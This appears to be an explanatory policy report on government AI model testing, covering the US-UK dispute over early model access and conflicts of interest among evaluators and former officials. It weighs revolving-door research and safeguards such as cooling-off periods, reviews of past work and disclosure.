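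The institute has no legal power to make a lab hand over a model. In late September 2026 the White House asked companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving the institute early access. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the administration said these were American companies and the United States should test their systems first. The companies did not object, according to Politico, as cited by Kommersant. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

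The block went ahead even though the two governments had announced a year earlier, in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, that they intended to use their expertise in AI evaluation for their "collective security".

Washington had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. He was confident that the institute could now test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Bloomberg had earlier reported that Anthropic did not share the latest version of Mythos with the institute and gave it no explanation.

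Britain could pass a law requiring labs to submit models for testing before selling them there. A lab might then leave the British market, which is much smaller than the American one, or the US government might forbid the lab to comply. Britain has been more willing to test models and publish the results, but the United States has more power over the companies that build them.

The block also removed a useful check. When two governments test the same model, each can notice the other's errors or softened conclusions. If the American testers had missed a dangerous fault during those weeks, the British would have had less chance of finding it before release.

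Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, plans to use the country's G20 presidency to pursue "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body that would set rules for containing models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents, CNA reported. Such a body would be harder for a single president to redirect than CAISI. But it would still need access to American models, and Trump has promised to resist attempts to restrain the technology.

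### Where former government experts work

People who designed or oversaw government AI tests now influence several parts of the debate. The table lists three of these people, along with Burns, who moved from a lab to the government.

| Person | Government work | Work outside government | Role in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from 2024; adviser to its successor | Formerly at OpenAI; joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026 | Helps oversee a lab; reported candidate to advise the planned Standards Authority |
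| Elham Tabassi | Chief AI adviser at NIST and chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute | Brookings Institution, a think tank | Proposes and criticises standards from outside |
| Vinh Nguyen | Chief AI officer at the NSA | Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank | Proposes and criticises standards from outside |
| Collin Burns | Briefly directed CAISI (now CAISSI) in 2026 | Formerly at Anthropic | Lost his government post because of his earlier work |

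Christiano has held the most roles. He founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) reported that his job at the institute was to design and conduct tests of the most advanced models. In September 2026 李 described him as an adviser to the government centre and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The same article named him as a possible scientific adviser to the Standards Authority, though the organisers had not yet approached some of the people on their list.

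If Christiano took that post too, he would at once advise the government's testers, help govern a lab they test and advise the body that accredits the lab's auditors. His seat on the Foundation's board matters because one of its committees hears disputes between OpenAI and the evaluator Transluce. None of this shows that he has favoured OpenAI, and a board member who knows how to test models could make the company more careful. But each organisation needs rules on which decisions he should stay out of.

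The reported candidates also include METR's founder, Beth Barnes. If she became a scientific adviser, she could help write standards for accrediting auditors while leading an evaluator that might seek accreditation. Two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, were candidates for other senior positions. Krishnan's expertise was in technology investment, according to AP, so his government experience does not make him an evaluator.

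Tabassi and Nguyen have tried to influence standards without joining a lab. They helped write the Council on Foreign Relations article that proposed keeping AI companies' money out of the process of defining "safe" and "tested". Because they work for think tanks, they can criticise a weak standard without losing access to a lab's models. But they are less likely to see unreleased models, so their knowledge of how labs test them may go out of date quickly.

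Kelly negotiated the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with other countries' testing bodies before she left in February 2025. A new standards body would benefit from someone who knows which terms labs have already accepted. If a lab claimed that it could not give evaluators four weeks, for example, a former official might know that a competitor had already done so. Even if confidentiality agreements prevent former officials from revealing such details, those officials can still recognise an unreasonable demand.

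Tabassi, Nguyen and their co-author Kat Duffy warn that people who can test frontier abilities in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource and are increasingly concentrated in private companies. The need for security clearances adds to the shortage, now that parts of the government's tests are classified. A rule that excluded everyone with links to a lab or a government would leave very few people to run a serious audit.

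One argument against relying on former officials is that every tester who leaves a public body takes scarce skills that it cannot easily replace. At a centre with money for at most 33 specialists, losing three would remove about a tenth of the technical staff. Labs can pay more than most governments, and a tester who hopes to work for a lab may not want to embarrass it. Former officials may also keep friends at the agency, who could treat them or their new employers more leniently.

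### The charges against METR

Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their personal ties to labs and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Christiano. An Anthropic employee has also left to work for METR.

METR repeated that it takes no funding from frontier labs. A spokesperson added that Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small, and that people from frontier labs were well suited to evaluate models.

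The first reply covers payment but not marriage or friendship. The timing is a better defence, though the investigators' report and Christiano's appointment were only weeks apart. METR could strengthen its reply by stating when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the seat. The investigators also kept pursuing the gaps in OpenAI's data, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to protect the company.

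The charge about effective altruism concerns a different bias, since someone who believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may judge a lab too harshly. A lab could reasonably ask another evaluator to check that person's conclusions. A former Anthropic employee might be too kind to Anthropic or, after an unhappy departure, too hard on it. METR can reduce both risks by keeping that employee off its reviews of Anthropic.

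Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies and would prefer other firms. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI for clients. Choosing such a firm would avoid some of METR's ties but introduce others, because a contractor may hesitate to criticise a model that its government customers want to use.

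### Studies of people who changed sides

Research on other industries suggests that officials' behaviour depends on where they hope to work next. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They asked whether lawyers who wanted a private job treated companies gently to please future employers or pursued cases aggressively to show their skill.

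On average, the results favoured the second explanation. Lawyers who later moved to private law firms had generally achieved tougher outcomes, though deHaan and colleagues found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. The study covers only cases the SEC brought, so it could miss a lawyer who helped a company by persuading colleagues not to sue. Law firms may also hire the toughest lawyers, in which case the prospect of a job did not make anyone tougher.

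*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found the opposite pattern among credit analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated. Before changing jobs, these analysts gave their future employers inflated ratings compared with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The researchers found no such inflation in their ratings of other companies, so it is unlikely that the analysts were just generous by nature.

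The two results are compatible because the jobs were different. A law firm can use a tough lawyer's skill in many cases, while a company that wants a good credit rating gains directly from a lenient analyst. A government tester who joins a lab while assessing its model is much like the analyst. One who moves to METR or a think tank is more like the lawyer, since these employers want skilled testers and do not sell the model. Neither study covers people like Burns, who leave a company to work for its regulator.

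Publication probably also affects which incentive is stronger. An SEC lawyer can build a reputation through cases that any law firm can look up. When a testing body keeps its reports secret, a tester who finds a serious fault gets little public credit, but the lab knows how the tester treated it. By halting publication, CAISSI may therefore have made lenient testing more attractive to staff who want to work for a lab. This is an inference from the two studies, and nobody has tested it on AI evaluators.

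Researchers could detect the inflated ratings because several agencies had rated the same companies. An overseer could likewise compare CAISI's results with UK AISI's on the same model, if both had tested it under similar conditions.

### Cooling-off periods, reviews and disclosure

A cooling-off period bars people from working for a company they recently examined. American company auditors face a version of this rule under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An audit firm generally may not audit a company whose chief executive or senior finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. Federal ethics law does not generally stop a government tester from joining a lab, but it requires officials to stay out of decisions that affect a company they are negotiating a job with, and it restricts how they may lobby the government after they leave.

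A ban can make recruitment harder, especially if former officials receive no pay while they wait. Paying one specialist for a year would cost $300,000 under the earlier assumption, or 3% of CAISSI's budget. If three people left in the same year, the payments would use 9% of the budget without funding any tests. A narrower rule would bar testers only from joining labs whose models they had assessed in the past 12 months, so they could still join evaluators, universities or other public bodies. The findings on credit analysts support this narrower rule because the bias appeared only in ratings of the future employer.

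Another safeguard is to review employees' past work when they change jobs. When a company hires an analyst who recently rated it, the Dodd-Frank Act requires the rating agency to check whether a conflict of interest influenced those ratings. A testing body could do the same by having a second team read the logs and repeat a sample of the tests. This would cost less than paying every leaver a year's salary, and expecting a review would give staff a reason to be careful. The review could come too late if the model were already on sale.

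Disclosure is cheaper still. A public body or private evaluator could publish each assessor's former employers, relevant investments and close family ties, and the date any job talks with a lab began. Readers could then judge the charges against METR without relying on press reports. But disclosure does not remove bias, and in the experiment by Moore and colleagues, even an imaginary client influenced the accountants. An assessor with a close tie should therefore also withdraw from the relevant decisions.

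Withdrawal works only if someone equally competent can take over. At a small centre, the only person able to judge a biological test may be a biologist who used to work for one of the labs. Two government bodies could lend each other staff for such cases, although classified tests would limit which people Britain and the United States could exchange. Better pay and secure posts would reduce conflicts of interest, because testers who expect to stay in public service have less reason to think about their next employer.
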